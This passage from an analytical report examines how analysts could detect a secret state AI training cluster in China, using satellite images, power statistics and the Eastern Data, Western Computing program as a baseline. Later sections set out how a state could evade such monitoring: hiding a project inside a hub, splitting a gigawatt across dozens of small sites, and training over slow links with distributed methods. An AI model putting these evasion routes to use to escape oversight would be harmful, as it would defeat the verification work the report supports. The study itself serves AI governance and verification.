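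### The CIA and the Urals power board

The CIA faced the same problem in the 1950s, when it wanted to know how much electricity Soviet nuclear plants in the Urals used. A uranium enrichment plant's output depends directly on its power supply, but the Soviet Union kept information about the region's grid secret. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt describes how his colleague Charles Reeves worked out the plants' electricity use, starting from a magazine photograph.

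The photograph, published in the Soviet weekly *Ogonëk* in July 1958, showed a control room in Sverdlovsk. A diagram on the wall mapped the region's power plants, lines and substations, with tape over the names and meters. Reeves, who had once managed the flow of electricity around Boston, recognised a hydroelectric station because he had seen the arrangement of its lines in a trade journal. Starting from that station, he identified the other plants using 103 items from the Soviet press, reports from returned prisoners of war, and pictures taken from balloons.

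In April 1959 Reeves estimated the power supply to the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and a detailed study of the images showed that the estimate was about 10% too high. Lowenhaupt chose to recount this one success and doesn't say how many similar attempts failed.

Reeves estimated power from the lines and generating stations. CIA economists were meanwhile trying to estimate energy from statistics, by subtraction:

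energy used by the nuclear plants = energy generated − energy used by everyone else

In a place like Ulanqab, an analyst using the economists' method would need a very accurate figure for the ordinary load. If the city's other users averaged 5 GW and the analyst knew that figure to within 10%, the estimate for the data centers could be off by 0.5 GW. The analyst could still detect a gigawatt site, but would miss a campus the size of Horinger, because its 170 MW of IT power is smaller than the error.

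## China's Eastern Data, Western Computing program as the baseline

Since 2021, the Chinese government has steered data center construction to Inner Mongolia and other inland regions with more land, wind and sun than the crowded coast. A gigawatt of new data centers in Inner Mongolia would therefore not be suspicious in itself. An analyst can use the documents of this national program, Eastern Data, Western Computing, to predict where large data centers should be built even if no secret effort exists, and then look for sites that don't fit.

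### Eight hubs and ten clusters

According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), the idea for Eastern Data, Western Computing appeared in a March 2020 paper from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency. Hanso counts the program as China's fourth national project for moving a resource across the country, after water, electricity and gas. The official *Implementation Plan for Computing Hubs* (2021) called for coordinated siting, lower energy use and Chinese-made technology. It also warned against a rush to build that would leave supply and demand out of balance.

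The Chinese government announced eight hubs when it launched the program in February 2022. Each hub is a region in which planners marked out one or two clusters for most of the large data centers. The last column lists some of the investors that Hanso names.

| Hub | Clusters | Investors include |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Alibaba, China Telecom |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu, Yangtze River Delta | Huawei, ByteDance, China Mobile |
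| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan | Baidu, ByteDance, China Unicom |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | China Mobile, China Telecom |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Huawei, all three state carriers, state banks |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Huawei, Tencent, China Telecom |
| Gansu | Qingyang | China Mobile |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Tencent, Baidu, Amazon Web Services |

Ulanqab isn't one of the ten official clusters, although Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) describes it as the country's largest base for AI computing. It lies within the Inner Mongolia hub, and Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* treats it as a cluster alongside Horinger. An analyst who checked new sites only against the official list would mistakenly flag every one in Ulanqab.

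### Rules on siting, efficiency and power

In July 2024 the government published firmer rules in its *Special Action Plan for Green and Low-Carbon Development of Data Centres*. New large data centers should go to the hub clusters first, and the hub regions were to receive at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025. The plan supports moving work to the western hubs if it doesn't need an immediate response. Officials should in principle not approve new clusters or large sites in a city where established data centers have filled less than half their racks.

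The same plan set a 2025 target of a national average PUE below 1.5. Hanso reports stricter limits for the program's own data centers, 1.25 in the east and 1.2 in the west. Hanso also reports an official goal for new data centers in the hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources.

These limits are another reason to think that Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4 is too high for new western sites, even allowing for the difference between average and peak PUE.

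The government has since tied the program more closely to energy policy. In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, Ma (2026) explains that the five-year energy plan released in June treats computing as an electrical load to plan for and promotes direct connections to wind and solar farms. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions that waste the most renewable power. Ma also cites reports that more data centers will go to Qinghai and Xinjiang, which are outside the original eight hubs.

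### Who carries the program out

The NDRC and the National Data Administration, an agency set up in 2023, coordinate the program with the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the energy agency, according to an official interviewed on Huanqiu. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reports that five agencies issued a plan in December 2023 to speed up a national computing network. The network is meant to let customers send computing jobs wherever there is spare capacity.

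Provincial officials lead working groups for several of the hubs, and local governments offer companies subsidies and cheap land. Hanso writes that some local officials exploited the rules to collect central subsidies. Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they have found customers and installed equipment, to discourage empty buildings.

State carriers do much of the construction, and in some places they began before the program existed. China Telecom started work at Horinger in 2011. China Mobile has since opened a large site nearby, and three national banks have planned their own. According to Sinocities, Ulanqab seems to have attracted more private investment, including data centers for Apple and the video company Kuaishou. Ma suggests that China's technology companies may rely as much on state-backed data centers as on their own, which would help explain why they spend so much less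 than American companies.

### Departures from the baseline

An analyst can compare a new site with the program in place, size, speed, power supply and ownership. A departure matters only if it is more common among secret projects than among ordinary ones:

odds after = odds before × (share of secret projects with the feature / share of ordinary projects with it)

Suppose an analyst gives a site a one in 1,000 chance of belonging to a secret program, then learns that it lies outside the hubs. If the government exactly met its target of putting 60% of new capacity in the hubs, 40% of ordinary new capacity is outside them. Even if every secret project were outside the hubs, the site's location would make it only 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as likely to be secret, raising the chance to about one in 400.

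Many sites outside the hubs have a public explanation. Chindata, which gets most of its revenue from ByteDance, built a very large data center near Datong in Shanxi, which has the same cool climate as its neighbors. Xinjiang has a data center with computing power equivalent to about 12,000 H100s that serves Chongqing and other cities, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The Chongqing city government's June 2026 implementation plan supports building more data centers there, with clusters of at least 10,000 chips.

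Construction speed is not a much better warning sign. Caixin Global reports that data centers in China usually take 6 to 12 months to build and that a modular one in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days. Building 100 MW in ten months is therefore routine, though finishing several hundred megawatts in six months would be unusual. A single site running at 500 MW would also stand out today, but it may not by 2028 if companies carry out their published plans.

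A new coal plant that supplied only one hub data center would be worth investigating because it would conflict with the 80% goal for green electricity. State ownership is common, so it is weak evidence of a frontier AI cluster. Hanso reports that in Xinjiang even the Production and Construction Corps, a state organization with commercial and paramilitary roles, is responsible for 37 data centers and has ten more under construction.

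Several departures from the baseline at one site are much stronger evidence than one. Three independent departures, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, would raise the chance from one in 1,000 to about one in 65. But they are seldom independent. A site in the Xinjiang desert, for example, is likely to have a state owner and its own power supply whatever it is for.

### What the national totals count

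Everlyn and colleagues count more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a total capacity of over 24 GW, compared with 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026. They calculate the total from individual buildings and leave out about 20 GW of projects with an expected opening date and another 30 GW of announced projects.

Definitions can account for much of the fifteenfold spread in published estimates. Adding both groups of future projects would triple the total to 74 GW. Counting facility power instead of IT power would multiply it by 1.5, assuming a PUE of 1.5. Counting every rack instead of only those in use would multiply it by another 1.7 if 60% are in use. Two analysts who found the same buildings could therefore differ almost eightfold, and any buildings one of them missed could widen the gap.

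Chinese officials often measure data-center capacity by counting racks. The *Research Report on China's Green Computing Power* (2024), from a government research institute and the Horinger New Area, gives 8.1 million standard racks in use at the end of 2023, consuming 150 TWh a year. At 2.5 kW per standard rack, that is about 20 GW of capacity. A cabinet of 72 Nvidia chips equals at least 40 standard racks by power, but it counts as only one rack if officials count physical cabinets.

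Electricity use offers a rough check on the 24 GW. China Youth Daily reports that computing centers used 170 TWh in 2025, an average of 19.4 GW. If the 24 GW is IT power, the facilities could draw about 36 GW at a PUE of 1.5, so they used about 54% of their capacity. That would fit two-thirds of the racks being filled and running at 80% load. The true share was probably a little higher, because operators have added capacity since 2025.

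Official totals in operations per second are the hardest to compare with satellite estimates. Hanso gives 268 × 10¹⁸ for September 2024, and *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 × 10¹⁸ for June 2025. The earlier figure is for 32-bit arithmetic and the later one is for 16-bit, which an H100 performs more than ten times as fast, so the roughly threefold difference does not show that capacity tripled in nine months.

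Local targets can be very optimistic. Zhongwei aims for 800 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic by 2027, more than all of China had in June 2025. Reaching that would take about a million Ascend 910Cs, more than Huawei had sold by March 2026. Hanso also considers the target infeasible.

China's share of AI computing is smaller than its data-center power suggests. Its 24 GW of data-center power is 43% of the American total, but Tao cites Epoch AI estimates that China had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 and the United States about 70%. Much of China's capacity serves ordinary cloud customers, and its AI chips do less computing per watt.

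### Empty racks and a shortage of AI capacity

Chinese officials define occupancy as racks in use divided by total racks, according to a glossary on the Beijing city government's website. Hanso reports that an industry association in Beijing found rates of 34–41% in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. Epoch AI uses 76% for Horinger, which is about twice as high.

Hanso attributes the empty racks partly to local governments that built for subsidies without checking demand. Distance is another reason, because a private line carrying one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be 75% of the total cost of a computing task. Many western data centers ended up mostly storing data, and software written for one site often wouldn't run at another.

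Yet Alibaba Cloud ran out of capacity in Ulanqab after demand jumped in late 2023, according to Caixin Global. Capacity can run short while racks are empty because most of the empty racks are unsuitable for AI. Everlyn and colleagues explain that Chinese operators built "retail-first", for customers who needed little space, while AI companies want whole buildings with far more power per rack.

An older hall with 4,000 standard racks, half of them empty, would have 5 MW to spare. That is enough for at most 50 Nvidia racks, or 3,600 chips, and only if the owner rewires the hall and installs liquid cooling. A company that needs 100,000 chips gains almost nothing from such halls, however many there are. Even a company with a suitable building may be unable to fill it, because chips are scarce.

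A nearly empty hall in Zhongwei is therefore ordinary, but a large new one is harder to explain, because the 2024 rule should prevent its approval when occupancy is 34–41%. However, the rule applies only "in principle", and Qingyang planned to double its computing capacity in 2025 despite similar vacancy. There are probably many such exceptions that have nothing to do with secrecy.

### The largest known AI sites

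The table lists five of the largest AI sites identified in China. Galaxy's planned power comes from Tan and colleagues, and the other figures come from Epoch AI.

| Site | Hub | IT power now (MW) | H100e now | Planned or projected (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | Inner Mongolia | 221 | 123,000 | 700 |
| Huawei Wuhu | Yangtze River Delta | 197 | 53,000 | 453 |
| Huawei Horinger | Inner Mongolia | 170 | 81,000 | 351 |
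| Alibaba Zhangbei | Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | 169 | 32,000 | 169 |
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | Inner Mongolia | 118 | 48,000 | Up to 800 |

All five Chinese sites in the table are in the program's hubs, as expected. Together they have 875 MW, less than 4% of China's 24 GW of capacity, and 337,000 H100e, less than a quarter of Colossus 2's total. The rest of China's capacity includes much ordinary cloud computing and an unknown number of AI sites that aren't in the table.

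Some of these sites are openly meant for AI. VNET has said its Ulanqab campus is oriented toward large language models and handles training-related requests, according to Epoch AI. The campus is part of a plan for 10 GW by 2036, including three gigawatt-class clusters. In Wuhu, 15 companies, including Huawei, have built data centers with a total investment of $37 billion, according to OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower*.

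Half of Zhangbei's 169 MW is expected capacity that no published image has confirmed. In December 2025, some chillers on two of its newer buildings had snow in their fan holes. Epoch AI inferred that these chillers were off, because warm air would have melted the snow, but it expected the upgrade to be finished by 3 January and has counted the full capacity since then.

The Chinese developer Z.ai may have a larger site than any of these. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* relays a Bloomberg report that the company has finished a gigawatt data center and switched on part of it. The report relies on one unnamed source, and the capacity in operation could be 50 MW or 500 MW.

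The table also misses most of the load in Ulanqab. The city's statistics bureau reported that internet data services there used 4 TWh in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin Global, an average of about 920 MW. Xinghai's figure for the computing industry is lower, at 752 MW, perhaps because the two categories cover different companies. VNET's campus would account for about 250 MW of the load, and Galaxy wasn't running yet. Alibaba Cloud, which operates nearly half of the city's data centers, probably accounts for much of the rest.

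### Galaxy: announced, built and operating

Envision's Galaxy campus shows how a site can have several capacity figures at once. The largest come from Envision (2026), in which the company described the campus as "designed to scale to over 2GW of capacity" and said the main building could support up to a million AI accelerators once complete. Global Times repeated both numbers the same day.

A day later, *Envision Turns Wind Power Into AI Power in Northern China* (Lu, 2026) described the 2 GW differently. A company spokesperson told Yicai, Lu's news service, that 2 GW of renewable generation, including wind, backs the data center.

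| Figure | Source | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2 GW | Envision | Capacity of the campus at some future date |
| 2 GW | Lu, from a spokesperson | Wind and other renewable generation |
| 1 million chips | Envision | Maximum for the finished main building |
| Up to 800 MW | Tan and colleagues | Planned IT power, due by the end of 2027 |
| 120 MW | Tan and colleagues; Enerdata | First phase, delivered in August 2026 |
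| 118 MW | Epoch AI | IT power operating since 1 November |

Lu's version fits the 800 MW plan well. At a capacity factor of 35%, 2 GW of wind turbines would generate an average of 700 MW. With 15% added for cooling and power conversion, 800 MW of computers running at 80% load would use 736 MW.

The million chips fit better with 2 GW of computing than with 800 MW. Epoch AI's factors give 1,570 watts of IT power for each Ascend 910C, so a million would need about 1.6 GW, and 800 MW could run only about 510,000. Envision may have been counting on a smaller chip or on later phases it hasn't scheduled. For now 800 MW is the best figure for the plan, because Tan and colleagues visited the site and specify that they mean IT power.

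None of these plans affects what Galaxy can compute today. An analyst should record 120 MW as built and 118 MW as operating, and keep the larger planned figures in a separate column with their dates. The "operating" date also needs care, because Epoch AI puts it 87 days after Envision declared the campus open, close to the three months Epoch AI allows for fitting out buildings at VNET's campus.

Even directories that look precise need checking. Data Center Map's *Envision Galaxy Campus* lists April 2025 as the scheduled start of construction, which would mean the first phase took 16 months, not "within a year" as Tan and colleagues report, though the first phase may have started later than the campus. The directory also lists a total investment of 3,000,000 yuan, including 900 million of the company's own money, so the total is presumably missing three zeros.

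The distinction between announced and built capacity also matters for the region. Inner Mongolia has 25 GW of announced data-center projects, according to Tan and colleagues, slightly more than the entire country has built. In August 2026 alone, it signed 12 computing projects worth about $27 billion, The Next Web reports. If an analyst used announcements as the baseline, data centers that had not yet been built would appear to be missing.

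### A state project inside a hub

A state effort placed inside a hub would match the baseline almost perfectly. Its planners would want what attracts commercial companies to Ulanqab: electricity at 0.3 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, an average temperature of 4.3°C and a network delay of 4 milliseconds to Beijing. If secret projects go to hubs as often as ordinary ones, the ratio in the formula is 1, and a site's location provides no evidence.

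The other features would hardly help distinguish a new project from those around it. In September 2026 nearly 30,000 construction workers were building 22 data-center projects in the industrial zone around Galaxy, according to a local report cited by Tan and colleagues. Alibaba, Apple and Huawei all have data centers within 6 km of the campus. A 23rd project with 200 MW, a state owner and a wind farm would look like its neighbors, and it would add less than 1% to the region's announced capacity.

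An analyst could still check satellite images for a construction site that isn't on the zone's list of approved projects. But that would fail if the planners registered the cluster as a state carrier's new cloud campus.

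## Separating a concentrated training effort from ordinary cloud construction

A building that its owner calls a cloud campus might be used to train a frontier model, answer chatbot questions or store customers' files. Satellite images can help rule out storage, because storage racks draw far less power than racks of AI chips and so need less cooling. Training and inference are much harder to tell apart, since the same chips can do both and give off the same heat for each megawatt they use.

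Training clusters differ from ordinary cloud data centers in how their chips communicate. During training, all the chips working on a model have to combine their results every few seconds, so they need fast connections across the whole cluster. For inference, a small group of chips can hold a copy of the model and answer questions without the rest. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a treaty could use this difference by allowing, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections but an outside link too slow for training. Inspectors could check the cables inside the building, but satellite images don't show them.

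A developer might also train a model for three months and then serve it to customers on the same chips. Epoch AI allows for this by defining AI data centers as sites that companies may use to experiment on, train and deploy models.

### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Identifying the user is difficult even at well-documented American sites. Epoch AI has permits and five high-resolution images for Google's site in Omaha, and Google undoubtedly owns the chips. But Epoch AI still marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

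In China, too, the company using a data center often doesn't own it. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's data-center capacity and rents nearly all of that share, roughly 5 GW, according to Everlyn and colleagues. GDS and VNET, the only two Chinese data-center landlords listed in the United States, won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and 2026. Most of the other orders presumably went to companies that disclose nothing to American investors.

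China's largest internet companies also use computing power outside China. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-center capacity these companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 GW, which implies about 2 GW in 2026. These figures exclude the hundreds of thousands of chips the companies rent from Western cloud providers. If they rent 300,000 chips as fast as an H100, those chips alone nearly match the five largest known AI sites in China, which together have 337,000 H100 equivalents.

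A Chinese developer could train a model in Malaysia, in a Singaporean company's building, on chips that an American company owns. An analyst who had found every data center in China would still miss that training run. This gap matters a great deal for estimating what Chinese companies can train. It matters less for detecting a secret state program, because a government is unlikely to run its most sensitive project on a foreign company's computers.

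### The skeptics and the reply

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was hard to tell the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from an image.

The objection about power is weaker now that Epoch AI can usually estimate a site's capacity to within a factor of 1.4, although actual consumption is still hard to measure. The objection about chip type remains strong, as Epoch AI's large revision for Huawei's Wuhu campus showed.

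Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a state could hide many clusters of that size. This is a serious problem for monitoring if a rival disperses its chips, but a concentrated effort with 100,000 H100s needs about 150 MW in one place.

Another of their arguments applies to concentrated efforts too. More than 80% of data-center power went to work other than AI, according to a 2024 estimate they cite, so a search for data centers mostly finds irrelevant ones. Some of those run classified government networks, which no state would want foreigners to inspect. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer than 20 factories make the world's AI chips, a much shorter list to monitor. However, a foreign government needs China's cooperation or a good spy to count the chips leaving a Chinese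 factory, but can photograph a building without either. They recommend both kinds of monitoring, with the emphasis on chips.

Heim also co-wrote a more detailed study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). It lists satellite images among 15 supplementary methods that are too limited or too easy to evade to verify an agreement by themselves. Its six main methods include security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, whistleblower programs and national intelligence. Satellite images would mostly help in choosing which sites to inspect.

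In its reply, the Federation concedes that ordinary satellite images can't show chips or other indoor equipment, but defends them as an independent check on construction and a source of broad capacity estimates. Images of the Ajman site support that defense, since they contradicted the owner's account of its progress. But the skeptics could accept the Federation's conclusion that images are valuable for verifying visible infrastructure "rather than for measuring compute or internal activities".

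An earlier Lawfare article that Heim co-wrote called large-scale AI development "detectable" because it often needs thousands of chips in data centers that use a lot of power. This is compatible with his later skepticism, because a government can detect a large facility without knowing what it is for.

### Why a good sign can still mislead

Suppose China has exactly 1,000 data centers, roughly the number that Everlyn and colleagues track, and one of them houses a secret training effort. An analyst discovers a sign that 95% of secret training sites would show but only 5% of ordinary data centers do. (All these numbers are invented.)

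That sounds like an excellent sign. But 5% of the 999 ordinary facilities is about 50, so the analyst ends up with a list of about 50 ordinary sites and, most likely, the target:

chance that a flagged site is the target = 0.95 / (0.95 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.9%

Now suppose the analyst finds a second sign with the same rates, and that it is independent of the first. Only about 2.5 ordinary facilities would show both:

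0.95² / (0.95² + 999 × 0.05²) ≈ 27%

With a third such sign, the chance reaches 87%. The table compares this result with two less favorable cases. In the "overlapping signs" column, half of the ordinary facilities that have one sign also have the next. In the last column, the signs are independent, but there is only a 10% chance that a secret site exists.

| Signs at the site | Independent signs | Overlapping signs | Secret site may not exist |
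|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 27% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 87% | 6.4% | 41% |

Overlap between signs weakens the evidence most. When three signs overlap, the analyst has a 6% chance of being right, which justifies buying more images but not accusing anyone. Requiring more signs also raises the chance of missing the target, which has only an 86% chance of showing all three.

### Testing the signs

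A hypothetical sign that appears at 95% of secret training sites and 5% of ordinary data centers is 19 times as common at the secret sites. Real signs are probably much weaker evidence, because each has a common innocent explanation.

Power density, the IT power per rack or per square metre of floor, is a good way to distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers. The estimate for the Horinger campus leaves out the North zone because of its power density. But Huawei spreads 384 chips over 16 racks, which at 1,570 watts per chip is about 38 kilowatts per rack, so a threshold based on Nvidia's 100-kilowatt racks would miss Huawei's halls. A dense hall could also have an innocent explanation, such as a commercial AI business. If 100 of the 1,000 facilities are dense, checking density can shorten the list to those 100, but it can't identify the secret site among them.

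A single very large site is some evidence of training, because a developer benefits from keeping the chips for a training run close together. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to happen in a few big data centers as long as nobody restricts them. But cheap land and electricity are also good reasons to build in one place, and DeepSeek reportedly wants its gigawatt site for inference. There may also be other sites just as large that nobody has found. In November 2025, Epoch AI's list covered only about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A year later, it still covered less than half.

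Fast links between nearby buildings would be better evidence if analysts could measure the traffic. If two buildings jointly train a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and exchange a two-byte update for each parameter every 10 seconds, they need 1.6 terabits per second. If they instead serve a million people at once, sending each person 50 word fragments a second at four bytes apiece, they need 1.6 gigabits per second, a thousandth as much. But one modern fibre cable can carry either load, so the trench looks the same in both cases.

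Cloud companies also connect neighboring data centers for ordinary reasons, such as keeping up-to-date copies of customers' files. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its Gemini Ultra model in several data centers over the company's own network. An analyst therefore shouldn't expect a special link at a training site, or rule out training because a site's links are ordinary.

Unusual security is weak evidence of a training cluster because ordinary data centers have fences, guards and cameras to protect equipment worth billions of dollars. Banks and government archives have similar reasons for secrecy. A state disguising a training cluster as a cloud campus would also have good reason to avoid conspicuous security.

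Military ownership narrows the list of possible users, but armed forces also need computers for payroll, logistics and weather forecasting. Documents can be more informative than images. Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters investigation that used procurement notices and patents to show that organizations affiliated with the Chinese military sought and used Huawei chips. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, separately analyzed several hundred military tenders for a report on the use of DeepSeek's models. Using a commercial developer's model is very different from secretly training a frontier model, and it doesn't require a frontier-size military data center.

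The absence of commercial tenants is hard to establish, because many Chinese landlords and tenants publish little about their contracts. A new building may also be waiting for its first customer. The lack of a known customer is more significant if thermal images suggest that the building has been running for, say, a year, though the owner may be using it for its own business.

Commercial sites often have dedicated power too. An owner may want electricity sooner than the grid can deliver it, as in Memphis, or a direct supply of wind power, as at Galaxy.

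Evidence about people may be a better indication of a site's purpose than any of these signs. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 in Google's paper on Gemini. If hundreds of AI researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same city, a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to investigate the large data centers nearby. This clue may weaken as AI systems become able to do more of the researchers' work.

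### Beijing Military City

Several of these signs can share one innocent cause. A military headquarters, for example, is likely to have heavy security, a military owner, no commercial tenants and its own power supply. An analyst who treated these as four independent signs of a secret AI cluster would greatly overestimate the chance that the site is one.

That is the main weakness of a claim about a construction site near Beijing. Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* says the Financial Times reported on 30 January 2025 that China was building a military command centre at least ten times as large as the Pentagon. A Spanish version of the report, El Cronista's *China está construyendo un complejo militar diez veces más grande*, describes deep pits across about 6 square kilometres, 30 km south-west of the capital. Military experts expected the pits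 to hold large bunkers.

Three of the newspaper's sources discussed the site as a command center, and they were fairly cautious about what lay underground. Renny Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst, said the evidence suggested "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways", according to 99.7 WTN's *US Intel* (2025). DefenseMirror's *China Building New Military Command Center* reports that Dennis Wilder, who once led the CIA's analysis of China, began his assessment with "if confirmed". A forum thread titled *Beijing Military City* quotes a former senior intelligence official who expected the site to replace an older command complex in the Western Hills.

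The AI claim comes from *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, by Joe Webster, editor of the China-Russia Report newsletter. Webster suggests that the site could hide a data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. He argues that the compound has plenty of room, an excuse for tight security and a lake for cooling, and that a single large campus is best for training.

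The Chinese site covers 1,500 acres, which makes it smaller than the campus Meta is planning in Richland Parish, Louisiana, on more than 2,000 acres. Webster compares the site with 92 acres for Meta's campus, but 92 acres is 4 million square feet, the floor area Meta announced for its buildings. Many airports also have room for a data center, so having the room is not evidence of one.

The security is equally uninformative. AsiaNews (2025) reports tight guarding and a ban on drones and photographs, but a wartime command center would need both with or without AI chips.

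Webster also thinks the lake could partly mask the data center's heat. A gigawatt of heat spread over one square kilometre of water is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as full midday sun, and it would continue all night. A lake heated that much would probably stay free of ice through a Beijing winter, which would make the site easier to spot in a thermal image.

Webster admits that a preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, but adds that the Chinese Communist Party would try to conceal any. If the Party could conceal everything, the review would find nothing whether or not there was a hidden data center, so the result would not make the claim more likely. If concealment is imperfect, finding nothing makes the claim less likely.

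A better test of Webster's idea would be to look for new high-voltage supply and large cooling equipment around the compound, since a frontier AI cluster needs both and a headquarters doesn't. A few chillers would mean little, because a command bunker probably has some servers. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a facility with 500 MW of IT power would need about 700 MW in total, or roughly two 220 kV circuits of the kind described earlier. Even if the computers and cables were underground, their heat would have to come out somewhere, and Epoch AI considers the massive chillers at large data centers hard to hide.

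## How dispersal and disguise weaken the evidence

A frontier AI cluster gives off the same amount of heat wherever its owner puts it. But the owner can spread the heat over many small sites, or release it where nobody expects a data center. Either choice costs time, money or performance and leaves traces of its own. (A government can also withhold electricity statistics, or try to keep satellite images off the market.)

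### One gigawatt in 50 or 200 pieces

The table splits 1 GW of IT power equally among sites. It assumes 2 MW chillers, a cooling overhead of 1.1 and Horinger's figure of 480 H100e per megawatt.

| Number of sites | IT power of each (MW) | Chillers at each | H100e at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 550 | 480,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 11 | 9,600 |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 2,400 |

Clymer's classifier missed only sites below 10 MW, which suggests that the 20 MW sites are large enough to find. The 5 MW sites probably aren't, because a building with three chillers could just as easily be a hospital.

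Finding a 20 MW site does little to show that it belongs to a frontier AI cluster. Everlyn and colleagues' totals for China work out to about 24 MW per facility, so a 20 MW site would be slightly smaller than average, and 50 more of them would raise the number of data centers by 5%. An analyst could find all 50 and list them as ordinary cloud data centers. Epoch AI told 404 Media that sites under 100 MW attract fewer reports and could add up to a significant amount of AI computing.

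More sites do give an observer more chances. If an observer has an independent chance p of identifying each of n sites as part of the cluster, then

chance of identifying at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 50 sites and a 5% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 92%. With 200 sites and a 1% chance for each, it is 87%. But on average the observer would identify only 50 MW of the gigawatt in the first case and 10 MW in the second. Finding a site would be much more useful if it led to the others, for example through a shared building design or contractor.

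Electricity data would be less useful for dispersed sites than for a single large one. A 20 MW site with a peak PUE of 1.4 and a load of 80% uses about 0.2 TWh a year, or 1% of consumption in a city that uses 20 TWh.

A gigawatt of computers spread across 200 buildings needs as many chips as it would in one, and probably more transformers, spare parts and staff. Baker and colleagues therefore think that whistleblower programs and records of who has held each chip could work even against many small clusters.

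### Training one model at many sites

The 50 sites are a frontier AI cluster only if they can train one model together. The simplest way to split the work is data parallelism, in which each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. The sites then combine their proposed changes to the model's parameters, update their copies and start the next step.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* worked through a 10 GW training run at 23 American sites on a 4,800 km fibre network. Each step would take about 5 seconds, and the aim was to spend no more than a quarter of a second combining the results:

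time to combine = fibre length × 5 microseconds per km + model size in bits / bandwidth

The first term is only 24 milliseconds. The second is the hard part, because sending an update for all 72 trillion parameters of the hypothetical model in time requires 6 million gigabits per second. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. A model with one trillion parameters would need about 71,000 gigabits per second on the same timetable, which two pairs of fibres could carry at the rates Epoch AI assumes.

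*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) is less encouraging for the builder. Its simulations indicate that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometres can leave chips idle for a significant share of the time. The two results can both be right, because a delay of 24 milliseconds hardly matters in a 5-second step but matters a lot if the steps are short or the sites have to exchange data several times in each one.

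Newer algorithms need much less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the chips into groups that train separately. The method splits the model's parameters into 24 fragments, and at each step the groups send one fragment to a central program, so each fragment is sent once every 24 steps. The groups keep training while the program merges the versions it has received and sends back the result. The program doesn't have to wait for a group that is slow or has broken down.

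This method used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional training and produced models of about the same quality. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for a conventionally trained one. In simulations with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, training split across eight separate groups of chips spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training. The method also worked with two generations of chips in one run, which would suit a country with both Huawei and Nvidia hardware.

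Google DeepMind (2026) used the same method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of just 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing connections between data centers can provide that bandwidth, so an observer can't count on seeing trenches dug for new cable.

These models are small. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), the 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly a seven-hundredth of GPT-4's total. Douillard and colleagues tested at most 16 groups, so 50 or 200 sites would go beyond their tests unless the builder combined neighboring sites into larger groups. But data parallelism over long distances has worked with larger models. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia tested it in 2025 on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 km apart.

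Companies already link sites when they can't get enough power and cooling in one place, as Shilov describes in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026). One commercial service joins two data centers 83 km apart, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026).

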